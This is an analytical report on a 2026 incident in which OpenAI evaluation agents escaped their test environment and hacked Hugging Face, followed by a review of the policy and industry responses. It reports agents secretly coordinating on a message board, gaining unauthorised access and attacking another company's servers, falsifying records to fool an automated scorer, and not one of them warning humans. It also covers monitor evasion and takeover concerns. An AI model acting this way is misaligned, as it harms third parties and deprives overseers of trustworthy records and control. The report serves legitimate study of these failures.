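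Most of what outsiders know about May and June comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The company hired security experts to validate the report's key findings, but the independent investigators looked almost entirely at the week of 7 to 13 July.

### Signs from May to early July

On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that relied on online documents, although OpenAI had cut it off from the internet. It tried to get online through an internal service that supplied agents with software, and failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note in the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but they could now exchange messages. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet, partly by using what they had read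 in the notes.

Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and agents going online when they weren't allowed to. It is unclear how the team interpreted this. The leaders who handled the next security incident didn't know that the board existed or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the software service. The next day a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. On-call staff correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board and moving through the network, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. They may have thought the test was working as intended, since a hacking test should produce activity that looks like hacking. Outsiders can't tell whether the decision was careless or ordinary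 without knowing how many similar alerts proved harmless.

Late on 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it stopped working. Security staff investigated on 5 July and found that somebody had taken it over. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used, and OpenAI paused some evaluations. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board. Staff had treated the incident as a break-in to repair, and on 7 July OpenAI approved a restart. Agents had a new board running the next day.

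### The intrusion, and who discovered it

On 9 July, OpenAI agents took over a program that another company's customer was running and used it as an outside base. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, a Saturday. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they had run their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI didn't know its agents were doing this.

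Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security alerts. The company then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading companies' models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff used an open-weight model on their own computers instead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish and that the company had told law enforcement. The company didn't know which model the agents used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one, and didn't mention that the attack might have come from a developer's own test.

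On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents that had gained administrator access to part of the company's own research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced, and on 20 July the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly admitted its role the next day.

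The alert of 19 July came from activity that OpenAI considers separate from the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out. Hugging Face might still have worked it out, because its investigation had found one of OpenAI's network addresses.

### What the outside investigators found

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They had the messages from the board and about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's own report. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved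 ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

The investigation also corrected OpenAI's (2026) first explanation of the attack, given in July, that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers they had obtained improperly, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. Among 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to do this, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their answers.

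The agents tried to fool the scorer by falsifying records, and at least 96 of the records contained faked entries. The faked entries that METR found were small and obvious tests, and almost all the reasoning about concealment concerned automated checks rather than people. But the falsification matters for future warnings because investigators depend on such records, and agents that were better at changing them could leave much less evidence.

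No agent is known to have warned a human. METR's search found between three and six that considered it, or fewer than one in 200. Some of these reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some raised the problem on the message board, as if the other agents were a suitable authority. One agent that knew the attack was outside its instructions wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This looks a lot like the smoke-filled room experiment, although nobody knows whether the causes are similar. A developer can't assume that at least one of 1,200 agents will speak up.

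METR's counts of agents and messages are more reliable than its findings about motives. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They caught the model making mistakes, and since it was also one of the two models involved in the attack, they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, however, and wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. The investigation didn't cover the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own systems. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who pointed out that the public evidence doesn't rule out that agents left hidden copies of themselves running there, though he doubted they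 had.

### Where the chain broke

The main signs got this far along the four links between a timely sign and an adequate response:

| Sign | Detected? | Understood? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access, May | By one team | Not by the leaders who later handled security | None that stopped it |
| Network alert, 27 June | By a security tool | Traced to the right agents, but not seen as urgent | The test continued |
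| Outage, 4–5 July | Yes | As a break-in, but not as agents working together | Repairs, then a restart on 7 July |
| Intrusion, 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, not OpenAI | As an AI attack by somebody unknown | Hugging Face cut off access |
| Alert about OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | By a security tool | Within about a day | OpenAI stopped the tests and admitted its role |
| More cheating as training went on | Only after the incident | Only after the incident | New checks on training |

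OpenAI detected three of these signs before the intrusion, so its main failure was in understanding them. The company says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That would have been useful, but a tool the company already had produced an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion.

Stopping that test might not have been enough, though. OpenAI interrupted its evaluations in early July, and the agents soon found new ways to communicate and get online. To prevent the intrusion, somebody had to realise that if one route was closed, the agents would keep looking until they found another.

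Other people at OpenAI had already learned this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the admission, describes a different internal model that could work for very long periods. Its instructions were to post some results only to an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way round its restrictions and published them on a public website. OpenAI paused access to the model, built a monitor that looks at whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks. In that case all four links held. But OpenAI left such safeguards off in the ExploitGym tests to measure what the models could do without them.

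Familiarity may have made the signs easier to dismiss. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee said that the incident felt like a big warning shot to people outside the company, but that inside it "related incidents have been happening for a while". The employee also said that staff always try to patch the holes models find but can't patch every one. Staff who have seen many small escapes with no serious consequences may come to treat the next one as routine.

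OpenAI responded much faster once an outside company had been harmed. It stopped all work on the research model by 25 July and paused some training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Earlier, it had been willing to restart its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over one of its own services.

### What the incident showed

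OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and argued that capable agents can now get around technical controls, work together without permission and do dangerous things that nobody told them to do. If that is right, escapes should become more serious as models improve, even at companies that fix the flaws behind this one. Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" and, in the subtitle of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that it might be the last warning people get. She expected that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, agents would probably be able to keep hidden copies of themselves running inside an AI company. If that prediction came true, the company might not notice or might not say so.

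Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue" the day after OpenAI's admission. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. On this reading, escapes depend mostly on the task and the test environment, and should become rare if developers set tasks that can be completed and isolate their tests properly.

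No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and tools it uses in its public products. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

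The claim that the agents did what OpenAI asked is weaker. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, replied that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. OpenAI hasn't published the exact instructions, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, but METR reports that OpenAI told each agent to use only one specified flaw. Some agents also deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain as an agent single-mindedly doing its job. Woodward was speaking a month before any of this was public.

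Kate Klonick, a law professor, argued that hype about the incident leads regulators to the wrong fixes. If she is right, lawmakers will write rules to prevent AI rebellion while companies keep making ordinary security mistakes that lead to similar break-ins. The incident did involve ordinary mistakes. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former auditor of nuclear plant safety systems, told Booth that a test environment connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems. OpenAI also didn't monitor evaluations by default, according to the employee Booth interviewed. A rule requiring companies to isolate and monitor dangerous tests would have addressed both problems, and legislators could support it whatever they thought about AI takeover.

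Klonick and those who see the incident as a warning shot would both expect more incidents if companies keep testing carelessly, but they should disagree about whether companies that test carefully would have them too. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The problem is therefore not limited to OpenAI, but all three companies may have had weak containment, so these cases don't show whether strong containment would prevent such incidents.

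Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought policymakers were overlooking the models that companies use internally. If she is right, serious incidents will keep coming from models no customer has ever used, and rules that apply only when a company releases a model will not cover them. The Hugging Face incident fits her view well, since the model that did most of the damage was never going to be sold. Booth reports that no American law governed the security of such models at the time.

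OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the incident either. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Booth that the reporting laws in California and New York cover only the most serious incidents. California's rule on models that deceive their developers to get around controls might have applied, but the agents were mostly trying to deceive an automated scorer. Hugging Face would probably have disclosed the break-in anyway, but without OpenAI's cooperation the public might have learned only that an unidentified AI had attacked the company.

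## What companies and governments did after the warnings of 2026

Employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Over the next four months some people only spoke about the danger. Others promised to act by a certain date, worked on binding rules, or changed how they train and test AI. Changes in conduct are the best evidence of how seriously people took the warnings, because a chief executive gives up almost nothing by endorsing a slowdown, whereas a company that delays a model gives its rivals time to gain on it.

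### The letter and the resignation

All 1,134 people who signed the letter on its first day worked for companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later it had more than 1,200 signatures, some from senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signers asked the American government to help build tools for slowing automated AI development in case a slowdown ever became necessary, but they did not have to agree that it already was. OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement that put the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

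The request resembles Barnett and Scher's proposal for an "Off Switch", though they also advocate using it. Unlike the 2023 statement on extinction, the letter included a specific task for officials.

In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. The post soon had more than 115 million views, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that people sometimes used an excessive fear of OpenAI or China to justify pressing on.

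Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). If a senior employee could write that in public, embarrassment was probably no longer what kept people there from acting.

### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, a few days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei thought that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with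 a network of hijacked computers. He wanted every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

Amodei also thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive people much or to act coherently by themselves, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models go wrong in instructive ways, and he thought an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good answer to the objection that delay is worthless without a plan for using it. It also implies that companies had to build fairly dangerous systems before slowing down became worthwhile.

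His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, much as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law to put this into effect, though he still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". The proposal, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*, would require companies at or near the frontier to assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, and again before releasing it. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block both training and release. The newest element is a wait of perhaps 60 to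 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one.

If each generation of AI models did most of the work of building the next, the wait would limit how quickly new generations could follow. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The rule would make little difference while a generation takes many months, but a large one if that time shrank to weeks. The word "significantly" weakens the rule, because a company could improve its models in many small steps and argue that none was large enough to require a wait.

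### The objections

David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI czar, asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) recounts in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. He wanted product liability to discipline them instead of government approval of models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. In November he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported, meaning that companies were trying to turn regulation to their own advantage. Vice President JD Vance had already said in Paris in February 2025 that when a big company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He also said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

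Anthropic does have an interest in the result. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a leader can gain from a rule that keeps everyone in place. But some of what Amodei asked for is hard to explain as regulatory capture. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with the law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would usually ask for the opposite. The rules would also spare small start-ups, though they might hold back one that was about to catch up.

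Sacks was right that a company can slow down alone, and Anthropic later did. But its rivals don't have to follow, which is why Amodei wanted a rule for everyone. Liability is a good remedy for something like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim is identifiable and the loss is small enough for a company to pay, but not for a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible or leave nobody to sue it. Europe's strict product liability rules start on 9 December and should soon provide some evidence of how well liability works for ordinary harms.

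Other critics think that talk of doom distracts people from what AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument against the 2023 pause letter, citing exploited workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. The alarm of 2026 doesn't seem to have had this effect on that year's congressional elections, when candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. But talk of doom can still distort policy if it leads governments to consult mainly the people building the technology. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either.

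### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the title doesn't imply an agreement on how to handle systems far more capable than people. The accord supports steps similar to the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. Because the accord is voluntary, Trump could respond to the alarm without reversing his opposition to regulation.

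The promises became more specific on 3 December. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Hiring the auditors a month earlier could help them prepare, but it also allows a company to meet the first deadline without passing any test. If the companies keep to these dates, they will have moved faster than the American nuclear industry, which took nine months after Three Mile Island to found its safety institute. But the promise will achieve little unless the auditors do for AI companies what that institute did for nuclear plants.

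The accord is voluntary, but California requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a company can make a promise harder to break by adding it to its framework. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. Like the hotline that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, it could help two rivals avoid misreading an accident even if they never agree to slow down.

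### Bills, investigations and a lawsuit

Members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
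| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Congress had passed none of these proposals, nor the AI Kill Switch Act. Approval before release would not by itself have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Evaluators inside the company might have seen the warning signs in May and June, and liability for unintended actions would have covered the damage to Hugging Face. The SAFE AI draft therefore fits the incident best, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. At METR's recent doubling time of 129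 days, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about nineteenfold in that time.

The November elections improved the chances of a strong law. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda. Any bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Transformer found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, but that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local contests. The Democrats' win is weak evidence that voters were responding to the events of July, since they could have had many other reasons to vote against the governing party.

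Regulators in Europe could act sooner because they already had the power. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The outcome is uncertain because some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the law would cover a model on sale but not a more dangerous one still in testing.

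American competition law was another obstacle. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The law forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, but courts usually want evidence of an actual agreement, so similar public statements may not be enough. Still, the suit shows why companies might hesitate to discuss a joint pause. A public warning can lead each company to expect the others to slow down, which can help them all do so without an agreement, and a court might mistake that for collusion.

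Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work could go ahead without one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce questioned in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A legal requirement to wait would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another.

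### What companies changed

OpenAI made the most immediate changes. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a September delay in training OpenAI's most powerful models, after an internal model got round safeguards and reached the internet. It is unclear whether these accounts describe one delay or two.

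OpenAI also improved its monitoring. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system it used on 21 July to watch its internal agents. In October METR reported that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that when testing began OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This fixes an important gap, since the first signs of trouble in May had appeared during training. But wider coverage doesn't guarantee that staff will understand an alert, and their failure to do so was the main one before the July attack.

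Anthropic announced its own changes on 30 November. It delayed the start of training for its next model from November until at least January, and may wait longer, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, though it is hard to judge from the number alone how serious they were.

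Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the wait that Amodei wants the law to set at 60 to 90 days. A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations of models a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to commercial pressure. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen it, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Staff can still use the model for safety and security research during the wait. Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic is free to drop them.

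A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about a quarter in six weeks. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7 or 8% that morning. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests investors may not punish caution as much as executives fear.

Companies kept releasing models. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, although its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, had backed Amodei's call in September. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the day before it announced that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research, so its pause in releases had lasted at most three weeks when Amodei disclosed it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was available by the middle of the month. These releases show that customers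 were still getting more capable models at a rapid pace that autumn, but they don't prove that nobody slowed down, because a delay in training may not affect releases until months later.

Later on 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew, with safeguards required before each increase. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, remarked that Altman sounded as if somebody else were running OpenAI. That is a fair criticism of the pace of OpenAI's own work, but OpenAI can't limit its rivals by itself.

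### What the July incident caused

Calls to slow AI had begun before the incident. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic revealed on 7 April that its Mythos model had found security flaws unnoticed for nearly two decades, which pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that on 4 June Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a pause, provided that well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped too. One mathematician told Scientific American that he doubted the call was genuine. Amodei was already complaining about slow politicians, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared them to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello.

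| Step | Connection to the July incident | Earlier origins |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Came a week after OpenAI's admission | Anthropic's June proposal had a similar aim |
| OpenAI's training pauses and wider monitoring | Direct response to escapes | Some monitoring already existed |
| Coxon's resignation | He cited recent security incidents, among other reasons | Worry about racing and models that recognise tests |
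| Amodei's September essay | One of his two reasons | The other was faster progress |
| White House accord | Unclear | The government's new role after Mythos |
| European investigations | Concern escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic | Powers from a law proposed in 2021 |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Amodei says no incident prompted the delay | Worry about AI building AI |

The letter was probably under way before OpenAI's admission, since a week is very little time to draft a text, collect more than 1,100 signatures and get official support from two rival companies. The signers also asked for tools to slow automated AI development, a concern that doesn't depend on agents escaping. Still, the incident may have persuaded some of them to sign.

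Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused it. But he had told every developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident were its own, so that incident could have influenced his decision even if nothing had gone wrong at Anthropic.

Without the incident, people would probably still have called for a slowdown in 2026, though perhaps later and with less support. AI was speeding up its own development, and METR would have had the same reasons to study that at Anthropic. It seems much less likely that OpenAI would have interrupted its training that summer, or that European officials would have asked how it contains its tests. The incident's clearest effect was therefore on how companies test and watch their models. Its effect on the pace of development is less certain. Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and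 the accord came within about three weeks of one another, so nobody can separate their effects with much confidence.

### Paralysis or gradual escalation

Yudkowsky expected that no event before AGI would make it generally acceptable to act, and that careless institutions would stay careless after a shock. Opinion among the AI companies moved faster than he expected. Parekh writes that Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed Amodei's September essay within hours. But Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, and Washington called it a hoax. As Yudkowsky predicted, people outside the companies could still dismiss the warnings as marketing or a bid for regulation. Those who accepted the warning mostly disagreed about what to do next.

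The order of events fits Grace's account better. A worrying model in April and a proposal in June preceded the incident. A letter followed it, then a pause in OpenAI's training, a resignation, a plan, an accord and finally Anthropic's delay. Each step gave the next person something to cite besides a private fear. The sharp rise in September looks more like a preference cascade than slow persuasion, but Grace's account allows for both.

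Concern also grew among people who thought the companies were doing too little. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on AI that improves itself. Coxon spoke at the protest. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic, a company known for its caution, now faced criticism from former allies, a sign that their standards had risen.

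Gradual escalation can still be too slow, as Grace suspected it would be. After the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021, a US agency issued a binding order within three weeks because it already had the power to do so. By 4 December 2026, 136 days after OpenAI's admission, Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would have roughly doubled in that time.
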